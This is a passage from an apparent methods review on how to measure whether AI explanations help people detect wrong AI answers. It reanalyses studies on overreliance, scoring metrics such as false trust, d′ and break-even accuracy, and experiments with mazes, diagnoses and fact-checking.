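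The reasoning that people read was also more one-sided than an AI's raw reasoning. The researchers had a language model rewrite the original trace from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for three reasons supporting the final decision in the long version, and for a clear decision without wording such as "difficult to decide" in the short one. Chen and colleagues suggest that an AI's reasoning naturally contains signs of uncertainty that could help people judge it, but their instructions probably removed many of those signs. The result is good evidence about short, tidy summaries of reasoning, which many AI products show, but weaker evidence about full traces.

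### What it costs to ask first

Asking people for a judgement before they see the AI's advice may change how they treat that advice. They may defend their first answer, or they may look harder at the AI's reasons after noticing a disagreement. If they see the AI's answer straight away, they may never form a separate view.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos used this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. They tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they can rely on the AI. In one design, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the others, they had to wait for the AI's answer or request it. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with showing people the answer and explanation at once, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

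If asking for a judgement first generally has this effect, a study that does so will underestimate how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary use, because most AI products show the answer immediately.

Later experiments suggest that the protection is limited. Everyone in the studies by Khanna and by Chen gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice, and explanations still made them follow the AI more. Neither study had a group that skipped this step, so we can't tell whether the effect would have been larger without it. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, showing people only part of an explanation, which was meant to make them think, reduced overreliance less than showing all of it.

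Xu and colleagues compared the two orders in their skin-image experiments. Half of the participants diagnosed each image alone and then again with the AI's help. The other half diagnosed each image with the AI's help and then reconsidered with the AI's output hidden.

The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. The estimated difference was half a point among people without medical training, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 points either way, and 2 points among primary care physicians, with an interval of about 7 points either way. But overreliance could have increased without showing up in these averages.

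Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who answered correctly only on images that the AI got right. Among people without medical training, seeing the AI's advice first raised their share by an average of 8.4 points across explanation types, but the increase was not significant after the researchers controlled for other factors. Among physicians, the share rose most, by 19.0 points, for those given a written explanation.

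This measure of deference is crude because each person without medical training saw only two wrong AI diagnoses, and anyone who got both images wrong counted as deferential, whatever the reason. Someone who ignored the AI and had a 30% chance of misjudging each image would get both wrong 9% of the time.

The abstract says more firmly that seeing the AI's advice first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, for both the public and physicians. Zewe reports that people became more deferential if they saw an explanation first, and suggests making users give their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. The evidence for this is weaker than these accounts suggest, and it concerns AI advice as a whole, because the diagnosis and its explanation appeared together in both orders. To test the explanation's timing alone, a study would have to show everyone the diagnosis at the same point and vary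 only when the explanation appears.

To measure how asking for a judgement before the advice changes the explanation's effect, a researcher can randomly assign some judges in each arm to give only a final answer. If the explanation has a larger effect on these judges, asking first weakened that effect. With judges split evenly among the four groups, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is twice that of the explanation's average effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many judges as detecting the average effect itself.

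A no-AI arm is a cheaper alternative, since nobody has to answer twice. If judges in that arm reach the AI's wrong answer by themselves in 40% of trials, and judges with the AI accept 60% of its wrong answers, then

s = (60% − 40%) ÷ (100% − 40%) = 33%.

This estimates how often the advice changed people's answers on average, again assuming that people who already agree with the advice don't change their minds. It can't identify which people changed their answers, so researchers who need to know whom an explanation misleads still have to ask each person for a judgement before and after the advice.

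### Carry-over from one item to the next

Judges usually see many items, and what they read about one can affect how they answer the next. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, studied this with 160 Americans who sorted photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. After six practice photographs, people judged 12 more with one of four kinds of support, then another six alone. The AI was right about all 12, but in one arm its explanations were wrong, describing features that didn't fit the style it had correctly named.

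| Support on the 12 photographs | Accuracy with support | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

The results don't clearly support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that wrong explanations damage people's ability to do the task alone. People who had read wrong explanations later did 12 points better than people who had received no AI help, and only 2 points worse than people who had seen just the answers. They did 9 points worse than people who had read correct explanations, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.085).

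The better evidence of false learning comes from people's own descriptions of the styles, which a language model scored for correctness. People who had read wrong explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the answers (corrected p = 0.046). They seem to have picked up some wrong ideas about what defines each style while still learning to recognize the buildings from the AI's correct answers. This result is tentative because each arm had only 40 people.

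If explanations teach judges about the subject, the arms become less comparable as the study goes on. Judges in the explanation arm may come to know more than those in the answer-only arm, or to believe more false things. Checkability studies have a further problem, because good explanations may teach judges to answer the questions themselves.

Students can also learn from feedback. Khanna and colleagues revealed the right drug after each question, which could teach students about the drugs and about how far to trust GPT-4o. Students' first judgements on later questions may reflect the explanations they had already read. If so, splitting the results by first judgement would no longer compare similar students. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem because, judging by the averages, first choices were right about equally often with and without explanations.

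Chen and colleagues gave no feedback, but everyone judged 20 candidates without the private fact before judging any with it. During those 20 rounds, people who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with the AI slightly more often. A habit formed in those rounds, rather than the reasoning about the current candidate, could partly explain why they made less use of the private fact. A study could check this by giving some people the private fact from the start.

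Showing each judge the items in a different random order spreads carry-over across items, so that it doesn't distort the results for particular ones. Carry-over can still affect every item after a judge's first, but the random order lets researchers compare the explanation's effect on early and late items. Researchers can also check the judgements made before the advice. If their accuracy changes differently over the session in the explanation arm than in the answer-only arm, judges are carrying something over from the explanations.

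## Scoring correct and wrong answers separately

An explanation can make judges more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Its effect on overall accuracy then depends on how often the AI is right:

change in accuracy = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss.

Here p is the AI's accuracy. The gain is the rise in judges' accuracy on questions the AI answers correctly, and the loss is the fall in their accuracy on questions it answers wrongly. On yes-or-no questions, the gain is the rise in the right acceptance rate and the loss is the rise in the wrong acceptance rate.

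In the skin-image experiment by Xu and colleagues, a written explanation added 4.8 points to lay people's accuracy when the AI was right and took away 6.5 points when it was wrong, compared with a diagnosis and a confidence score. The AI was right on ten of every 12 images, so the formula gives

0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5 = +2.9 points,

which is the overall difference that the researchers measured. If the AI had been right half the time, the same gain and loss would have given

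0.5 × 4.8 − 0.5 × 6.5 = −0.9 points.

So the choice of AI accuracy can decide whether an explanation seems to help or harm. The change is zero at the break-even accuracy, which is

loss ÷ (gain + loss) = 6.5 ÷ 11.3 = 58%.

The same calculation works for other experiments that compared an explanation with the answer alone.

| Experiment | Gain when AI right | Loss when AI wrong | Break-even accuracy |
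|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (odd facts) | 11.0 | 4.6 | 29% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 4.7 | 2.3 | 33% |
| Khanna and colleagues (drug choice) | 6.3 | 4.9 | 44% |
| Xu and colleagues (skin images) | 4.8 | 6.5 | 58% |

Few people would use an AI that is right less than 58% of the time. So with almost any AI in real use, all four explanations would look good if judged by overall accuracy, even though the estimated loss on wrong answers is above zero in every row.

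These percentages are rough. Judging by the p-values for the skin images, the standard error is about 3.6 points for the gain and about 4.1 points for the loss. Break-even accuracy would be 22% if the true gain were one standard error larger and the true loss one standard error smaller, and 90% if the gain were one standard error smaller and the loss one standard error larger. A study should therefore report the gain and the loss with confidence intervals, and use break-even accuracy only to illustrate them.

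Some explanations have no break-even accuracy because they help both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. In the law school experiment described earlier, a language model's explanation led people to follow more right answers and recover from more wrong ones, so by those estimates it would help at any AI accuracy.

### What has to stay the same

Applying the formula at a different AI accuracy assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same. That is most plausible when a researcher changes only the proportions of the same right and wrong answers, for example to estimate the result with fewer wrong ones. Even then, judges who rarely see an error may check less carefully.

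The assumption is weaker when the AI itself improves, because a better AI makes different mistakes. Suppose half of the wrong diagnoses were obviously wrong and the explanation persuaded nobody to accept them, but the other half were subtly wrong and the explanation raised acceptance of them by 13 points. The average loss is 6.5 points. If a new version of the AI makes only the subtle mistakes, the loss doubles to 13 points and break-even accuracy rises from 58% to 73%. The AI's new right answers will also tend to be on harder questions, where an explanation may have a different effect.

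The formula also treats all mistakes as equally costly. A reviewer who rejects correct work may cause only a delay, while one who accepts flawed work lets the flaw through. If accepting a wrong answer costs k times as much as rejecting a right one, break-even accuracy becomes

k × loss ÷ (gain + k × loss).

With a gain of 4.8 points, a loss of 6.5 points and k = 5, the break-even accuracy is 87%, so the explanation would do more harm than good even with an AI that is right 85% of the time.

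### Five formats for the same answers

The study of entrance-exam problems by Palod and colleagues shows how much can depend on the choice of score. DeepSeek R1, a language model that reveals its reasoning trace, answered the problems. Each of the five arms saw its answers in one of these formats:

- *Answer only.*
- *Reasoning trace*: the model's full working.
- *Summary*: a version of the trace in under 250 words, written by another model. Leading AI companies show users something similar.
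- *One-sided explanation*: an argument that the answer is correct, written afterwards by a third model, whether or not the answer was in fact correct.
- *Two-sided explanation*: reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be wrong, up to 250 words of each.

Each judge got eight problems. Four were the same for every judge, so differences between arms on those four couldn't come from one arm getting harder problems. The researchers drew the other four at random for each judge to cover more of the exam.

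Their main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

| Format | Right acceptance rate | Wrong acceptance rate | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

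(The accuracy figures don't follow exactly from the acceptance rates, apparently because the paper's tables count slightly different sets of judgements.)

False trust and the wrong acceptance rate can move in opposite directions, though they are easy to confuse. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, judges in the answer-only arm would accept about 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones. With the one-sided explanation, they would accept about 74 right ones and 58 wrong ones. They would accept four more wrong answers, yet false trust would fall from 47.3% to 43.9% because they would also accept about 14 more right ones.

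False trust is useful to someone who receives only the accepted answers and wants to know how many are flawed. The wrong acceptance rate tells a researcher how often judges miss an error when there is one, which is the main concern in a checkability study. False trust also depends on the AI's accuracy:

false trust = (1 − p) × W ÷ (p × R + (1 − p) × W).

A judge who accepts every answer has a false trust of 50% when the AI is right half the time, but 10% when it is right 90% of the time. Comparing false trust between studies with different AI accuracies is therefore misleading.

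### What the five arms support

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces both made people accept more answers, whether or not the answers were correct. The estimates for one-sided explanations fit this conclusion, but traces did not raise the rate at which people accepted wrong answers.

In the paper's own table, all four formats reduced false trust below the answer-only level, although the paper describes the two-sided explanation as the only one that did. Both the two-sided explanation and the summaries led judges to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but the summaries had smaller effects.

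Two-sided explanations still have the lowest wrong acceptance rate and the lowest false trust. Judges who read them accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as judges in the answer-only arm, while judges who read traces accepted 64.5%. By these estimates, two-sided explanations changed which answers judges accepted without increasing the share they accepted.

Another measure of discrimination, d′ from signal detection theory, also puts traces and two-sided explanations close together. It is

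d′ = z(R) − z(W),

where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Unlike the simple difference R − W, it allows for rates near 0% or 100% having less room to move. When acceptance of right and wrong answers rises from 60% and 40% to 85% and 65%, the difference stays at 20 points but d′ increases from 0.51 to 0.65. In the entrance-exam study, d′ is 0.16 for the answer alone, 0.39 for summaries, 0.44 for one-sided explanations, 0.54 for two-sided explanations and 0.57 for traces.

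But the study is too small to rank the formats. Each arm has about 100 judgements of wrong answers (25 people times four). With rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

√(0.25 ÷ 100 + 0.25 ÷ 100) = 7 points,

so a 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points either way. The 4-point rise in wrong acceptance with one-sided explanations and the 7-point fall with two-sided ones are both well within chance. Even the 11-point gap between those two arms is.

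The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person judged four wrong answers and the same two problems account for half of these judgements in every arm. An unusually persuasive explanation for one of those problems would affect a quarter of the arm's data. Detecting a 7-point difference with 80% power would take about 800 judgements of wrong answers per arm, or 200 people making four each, before allowing for this clustering.

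The best-supported differences are in how often people accepted correct answers. Traces raised this rate by 14.6 percentage points and one-sided explanations by 13.6, each a little over twice its standard error. Even these results are borderline, because the study compared four formats against the same arm. Still, it provides better evidence that explanations helped people recognise correct answers, or at least accept them, than that explanations misled anyone.

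The paper recommends two-sided explanations for people who aren't confident of solving the problem themselves. Judges who thought they might solve it with more time were most accurate with two-sided explanations, at 64.0% against 61.7% with traces. Those who said they could not solve it, the people of most interest in a checkability study, did slightly better with traces than with two-sided explanations, with higher accuracy (58.9% against 56.7%) and lower false trust (43.9% against 45.9%). These subgroups are smaller still, so neither ranking is reliable.

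One two-sided explanation was for an integral that the AI had evaluated correctly. The case against the answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong, but identified no mistake in the solution. A judge could reasonably ignore such generic doubts. The case against an answer would be more useful if the model raised specific objections to wrong answers and only generic ones to right answers. Researchers could check for this pattern before recruiting participants.

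### Why ratings of helpfulness mislead

After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked whether the explanation had helped the judge understand how the AI reached its answer. Judges said yes 83.0% of the time for one-sided explanations, 72.4% for two-sided ones, 64.0% for summaries and 56.5% for traces. One-sided explanations also had the highest wrong acceptance rate, and traces tied for the highest accuracy despite having the lowest rating.

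The paper's figures also allow a calculation of the acceptance rates for explanations that judges did and didn't find helpful:

| Format and rating | Right acceptance rate | Wrong acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Trace, not helpful | 53% | 22% |
| Two-sided, helpful | 73% | 45% |
| Two-sided, not helpful | 52% | 50% |

When judges found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They told them apart far better when they found the trace unhelpful. The pattern reversed for two-sided explanations, where judges did better when they found the explanation helpful. A researcher who had only the helpfulness ratings couldn't tell which format helped people catch errors.

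These figures don't show that finding the trace helpful caused people to accept wrong answers. Judges rated its helpfulness after deciding whether the answer was correct, so those who had accepted the answer may have been more inclined to call the trace helpful. Someone who noticed a mistake in the trace might well have said it didn't help, even though they found the error by reading it.

Buçinca and colleagues had warned about such ratings in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). In their experiments on judging the fat content of food, people's opinions of the AI's explanations did not predict how well they did the task with them. Results from tests of whether people could predict the AI's answers didn't carry over to real decisions either.

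Ratings contain some information about acceptance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI also agreed with its advice more often (r = 0.43). That accounts for about 18% of the variation in agreement, which includes agreement with wrong answers. Ratings can help a study learn whether people would choose to use a format, but they can't replace separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers.

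### Is it fair to count a sensible acceptance as a mistake?

A judge who accepts a wrong answer may still have made a good decision. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI is clearly sensible, even in the rare case where the AI is wrong.

They call the usual scoring *outcome-graded reliance*, which counts accepting an answer as appropriate if the answer was right. Under this rule, a loan officer who follows the AI's advice on two identical applications could be marked as relying on it appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, because only one borrower repaid. They prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, which counts following the AI as appropriate when the AI could be expected to do better than the person.

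The objection is correct about individual judges. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, judges alone are right 60% of the time, and the judges have no way to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Their best policy is to accept every answer, and it would be unfair to call them gullible for the resulting wrong acceptance rate of 100%.

However, a comparison between randomised arms doesn't depend on whether the judges were sensible. People in both arms see the same answers from the same AI, so if those who read the explanation accept more wrong ones, the explanation caused the difference. If sensible judges accept every wrong answer in a checkability study, the researcher learns that the format gives judges no usable sign of error.

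Another of Fok and Weld's examples, which they use against outcome grading, actually shows why it suits checkability studies. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories, and alone they are right 80% and 50% of the time. An AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them recognise perfectly when it is right. They follow it in those cases and otherwise rely on themselves, so Avery's accuracy is

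10% + 90% × 80% = 82%,

and Blake's is 55%. Outcome grading gives both of them an almost perfect score despite this difference. Fok and Weld see that as a flaw and recommend judging human-AI teams by overall performance. That makes sense for an employer choosing between Avery and Blake. But a researcher studying the explanations wants a score that ignores how well each person can do the task alone.

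Strategy grading is also hard to apply because the researcher has to decide what the judge could have known. If the researcher considers only past accuracy, the best strategy is always to follow whichever is usually more accurate, the judge or the AI, which could never lead to complementary performance. A strategy that takes the particular question and explanation into account could, but to grade it the researcher has to estimate how likely the AI was to be right given everything on the screen.

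### Scores that use the judge's own answer

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, collect answers before and after the advice and score only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. They use two measures:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR): among cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
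- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR): among cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

An explanation that helps people tell correct AI answers from wrong ones should raise at least one of RAIR and RSR without lowering the other. An explanation that only makes people more willing to follow the AI raises RAIR and lowers RSR. Explanations had a similar effect on the medical students in the study by Khanna and colleagues.

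*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) applied both measures to different kinds of explanation. RAIR was higher when the explanation included similar examples than when it was based on the features of the case. But RSR was between 1.0 and 24.6 percent lower with examples than with no explanation, so the examples seem to have made people more willing to give up their own correct answers.

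These measures work well for studying persuasion but suit checkability studies less well. RSR covers only questions that the person first answered correctly, and a checkability study needs people who mostly can't answer correctly unaided. Both measures also leave out cases where the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer. Schemmer and colleagues regard escaping from a shared mistake as collaboration, not reliance, but a checkable output should help people escape from such mistakes. The exclusions cover about two thirds of cases in the datasets assembled by Berger and colleagues. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that research on their validity across fields is still limited.

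Guo and colleagues account for luck and distinguish accepting too many AI answers from accepting the wrong ones. They compare the judge with the ideal decision-maker described earlier, who sees the question and chooses between the person's answer and the AI's.

Suppose a person and an AI answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 60 and both get 50 of those right. They disagree on the other 40, where the AI is right on 25 and the person on 15. Always following the AI gives 75 right answers, and picking the right answer in every disagreement gives 90. Now suppose a judge follows the AI on 20 of the 25 disagreements where it is right and 10 of the 15 where it is wrong. The judge rejects the AI's other 5 wrong answers, and so gets 50 + 20 + 5 = 75 right.

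Someone who also followed the AI 30 times, but chose the best occasions to do so, would get 50 + 25 + 10 = 85. The five points between 90 and 85 are the *reliance loss*, the points lost by following the AI too often. The ten points between 85 and 75 are the *discrimination loss*, the points lost by following it on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by 15, the number of points gained by choosing perfectly instead of always following the AI, which gives 33% and 67%.

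The scores count lost accuracy, so a judge loses almost nothing by following the AI when the two were about equally likely to be right. This answers much of Fok and Weld's objection. A designer can also use the scores to decide whether to aim for more scepticism or for better signs of error.

But the result depends on how much the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. Guo and colleagues' main reanalysis of the law school questions estimated the best possible choices from the study's own data, which in effect gave the ideal decision-maker the correct answers. Almost anyone would show a large discrimination loss by that standard. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases together, led to the same conclusions.

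The ideal decision-maker in their framework already draws every possible conclusion from the question and the AI's answer, so an explanation derived from these can't improve its choices. But such an explanation can help real judges, who can't draw all those conclusions themselves. For example, a proof in small steps may contain nothing that a perfect reasoner couldn't work out alone, yet make an error visible to someone who could never have written the proof.

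The rates at which judges accept correct and wrong answers are therefore still the most useful basic results of a checkability study. Measuring them doesn't require a first answer from the judge or a model of an ideal decision-maker, and they include the mistakes that the judge and the AI share.

### What a null average can hide

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Explanations seemed to make no difference. The table gives the average results in standard deviations.

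| People with AI compared with | With explanation (142 results) | Without explanation (228 results) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.62 | +0.65 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might focus less on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and AI. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), also found no significant difference between performance with and without explanations.

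This is fair evidence that adding an explanation doesn't reliably improve performance. It is weak evidence about overreliance, because a small average change can combine a gain on right answers with a loss on wrong ones. Across many studies with different AI accuracies, an explanation with the effects that Xu and colleagues measured could change performance by close to zero on average, even if it raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers by 6.5 points in every study.

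The average also combines very different explanations. A highlighted path through a maze and highlighted words in a review both count as explanations, and if one helps and the other harms, their effects can cancel out. The results varied far more than chance would produce. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other features of the experiments, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

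The comparison is also not randomised, because the results with and without explanations come partly from different experiments, with different tasks, people and AI systems. Even if those differences didn't matter, the gap of 0.03 in the first row has a margin of error of about ±0.17, judging by the published confidence intervals. The data are therefore compatible with a modest average benefit or a modest average harm.

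The same researchers reported a more favourable result in an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People's improvement over working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers.

That doesn't establish that explanations have started to help people judge answers. The improvement over working alone includes the effect of the AI's answer, and it was larger in studies where the AI was better than the people using it. In those studies, an explanation that only made people accept more answers would also have raised their performance. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory and did not correct for the number of features they tested.

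Neither meta-analysis separates trials where the AI was right from trials where it was wrong. To pool those results separately, researchers would need each study to publish the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers in both its answer-only arm and its explanation arm.

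## Telling explanations that allow checking from those that only persuade

A path drawn through a maze and highlighted words in a review are both explanations, but only the path lets a judge check whether the AI's answer is right. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the judge verify the answer, and that most explanations don't allow this. If they are right, researchers can predict which formats will help before running an experiment, provided they can recognise which explanations are verifiable.

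### Fok and Weld's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. To do better than either the AI or people working alone, judges must be able to tell when to follow the AI and when to overrule it.
2. An explanation helps with this only as far as it lets them verify the answer, meaning work out whether it is correct.
3. Most explanations in experiments describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by showing which words or numbers counted most. That rarely settles whether the answer is correct.
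4. Many tasks allow little verification with any explanation. Nothing in a defendant's file can show for certain whether that person will reoffend.

Fok and Weld conclude that explanations will rarely produce complementary performance.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Suppose someone asks an AI whether a maze has a way out, and the AI answers yes and draws a path. Following the path takes much less time than searching for one. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are quick to check but probably slow to find.

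A drawn path can show the judge that the maze has a way out, but no single path can prove an AI's claim that there is none. If the path runs through a wall, the judge knows only that this path fails, and the maze may still have another way out.

Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to say which exit has the shortest route. They predict that showing a path to the AI's chosen exit won't help a judge much, but that showing the shortest path to each exit will. The second prediction holds only if the judge already trusts the AI to have found the shortest routes. A judge can compare the lengths of the three paths, but can't tell from them whether the AI left out a shorter route to one of the exits.

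Fok and Weld also compare two displays that look alike. In the first, an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted article that says so. In the second, an AI says a film review is positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlighted sentence settles where Einstein was born, but the praise doesn't settle whether the review is positive, because the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld call an explanation like the second "plausible but wrong". An AI can also be right for a wrong reason, and a judge who notices the bad reason may then reject a correct answer.

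On this view, it matters little for a single decision whether an explanation describes the AI's real reasoning. A proof written afterwards is just as useful if the judge can check it.

### Is verifiability defined independently of the results?

Fok and Weld sort 29 earlier results by whether the explanation "enables verification". All five explanations that they judge to do so led to complementary performance, compared with three of the other 24. In those three cases, people also achieved complementary performance when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation.

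This perfect match is less impressive because Fok and Weld knew the results when they sorted the explanations, and they describe no procedure for the sorting. Some of their choices are hard to derive from the definition. For example, they count written arguments about law school questions as unverifiable but written arguments about trivia as verifiable.

Complementary performance is also a strict test of whether an explanation helps. If the AI is far more accurate than the judges, an explanation could help them catch many errors and they could still be less accurate than the AI. Some of the 21 failures may therefore be due more to the choice of AI than to the choice of explanation.

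Fok and Weld do point to a more independent definition, which comes from research on how groups solve problems. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos called a solution *demonstrable* if four conditions hold:

- The group agrees on a system of words or mathematics for the problem.
- The group has enough information to reach the solution.
- Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.
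- The member who has the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

A researcher can assess the first two conditions by inspecting the task. The third depends on the judges, so the researcher has to measure it before the main experiment to predict the results from the theory. Experiments that set the difficulty of checking in advance test the theory better than a table of past results.

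### The same path, drawn or written

Vasconcelos and colleagues did this in five experiments with 731 people. In the first four, people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path crossed a wall.

Showing the path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could solve easily without help. It reduced overreliance in 50 by 50 mazes. In 25 by 25 mazes, the estimate also suggested a reduction, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

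In the second experiment, some people got the path as written directions ("left, up, right, up...") instead of a line on the maze. The directions contained the same information but took more work to follow. People who read them accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. So the line helped by making the answer easier to check, not just by supplying the information. The directions didn't increase acceptance of wrong answers compared with no explanation, which is evidence against the idea that any explanation persuades.

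In a third, exploratory experiment, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but they made only about 45 judgements of wrong answers, so the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 7%. The software had to detect the illegal move to change the colour, and an AI system that could do this could withhold the answer instead.

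In the fourth experiment, people also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the fifth, people were willing to give up more of their bonus for a drawn path than for written directions, so they seem to have recognised which explanation saved them work.

These results are hard to generalise because each maze has only one reachable exit, so any path to a wrong exit must cross a wall. This meets the soundness condition in Kim and Lee's definition of checkability, at least for a judge who follows the whole path. Few tasks guarantee this. For example, an argument for a wrong diagnosis can have no flaw that a patient could see.

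### When the judge doesn't know what a right answer looks like

In an experiment reported in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. This seems at first to contradict the maze results.

Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as physician, surgeon or professor. All of them saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it. The researchers measured difficulty separately, by how much people disagreed when they answered without AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

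difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8.

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people spread themselves evenly over the five professions.

On easy biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with the AI's wrong answers less often than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose (p = 0.039 for the interaction). The published estimates imply that it disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of unaided people choose the same answer. On harder biographies, the highlights may have increased overreliance.

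The evidence is not strong, because it comes from 14 wrong answers and the same interaction was not significant for accuracy (p = 0.118). Compared with people's unaided decisions on the same biographies, decisions in both groups shifted towards the AI's wrong answers. The size of this shift did not differ significantly between the groups at any level of difficulty.

The biography results conflict with the maze results mostly because "hard" means something different in each task. A large maze is hard because the search takes a long time, but anyone can recognise a legal path. A biography is hard when it fits several professions, and highlighting the word "patients" doesn't tell the judge whether the person is a physician or a surgeon. An explanation can save a judge from searching, but it can't help much if the judge doesn't know what would make the answer correct.

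A checkability study should use tasks that judges fail without help because the answer takes a lot of work to find, or because they lack an idea that the explanation can supply and they can then test. A low score without help is not enough to make a task suitable, because judges who fail for lack of a standard for a correct answer have nothing to check the explanation against.

Zhang and colleagues say their result is consistent with Fok and Weld's theory because people can verify an answer when the decision is easy. But Fok and Weld's table lists word highlights of this kind as not enabling verification. The theory can fit the result whether or not highlights help, unless researchers decide beforehand which items people can verify.

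### Sources and visible contradictions

Kim and colleagues, who tested people on odd facts with the fictional AI Theta, also gave some answers with links to three web pages. The links were real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate. They helped judges more than the explanations did:

| What judges saw with the answer | Right acceptance rate | Wrong acceptance rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
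| Nothing (answer-only) | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Showing sources led judges to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as Fok and Weld's theory predicts for evidence that judges can check. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points, which cancelled most of the earlier drop. It raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points, so the break-even accuracy is 57%.

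However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and people opened one in only 26% of the trials that offered any. Trials took about twice as long when people opened a link (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1). When Theta was wrong, people accepted its answer 63% of the time if they opened a link, 76% if they were offered links but didn't open any, and about 80% if they had no links.

People chose whether to click, so the differences between these groups may partly reflect who was in each group. The acceptance rate was also somewhat lower even where nobody opened a link, so reading the sources may not account for the whole effect. Most people who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer.

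Contradictions within an explanation are even easier to check, because the judge doesn't have to leave the page. When Theta was asked whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water, it wrongly answered the skin, then explained that skin is 64% water and lungs are 83%. Judges accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself in this way, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent and about 73% when there was no explanation. These figures combine trials with and without links.

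The reduction fits the theory, but judges still accepted the answer 69.7% of the time, even though the error was on the screen and spotting it took no special knowledge. This is a problem for designers, because people may not check an explanation even when they can.

Si and colleagues found a similar trade-off between speed and checking in their fact-checking experiment. People took 1.0 minute per claim with a ChatGPT explanation and 2.5 minutes with ten Wikipedia passages. They spent about as long on a claim when the explanation was wrong as when it was right, so they don't seem to have noticed which explanations needed a closer look.

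The passages averaged 188 words each, so reading all ten in 2.5 minutes would require about 740 words a minute, roughly three times normal speed. Most people must have skimmed them or stopped early. Even so, on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, they did 19 points better than people who read its explanation.

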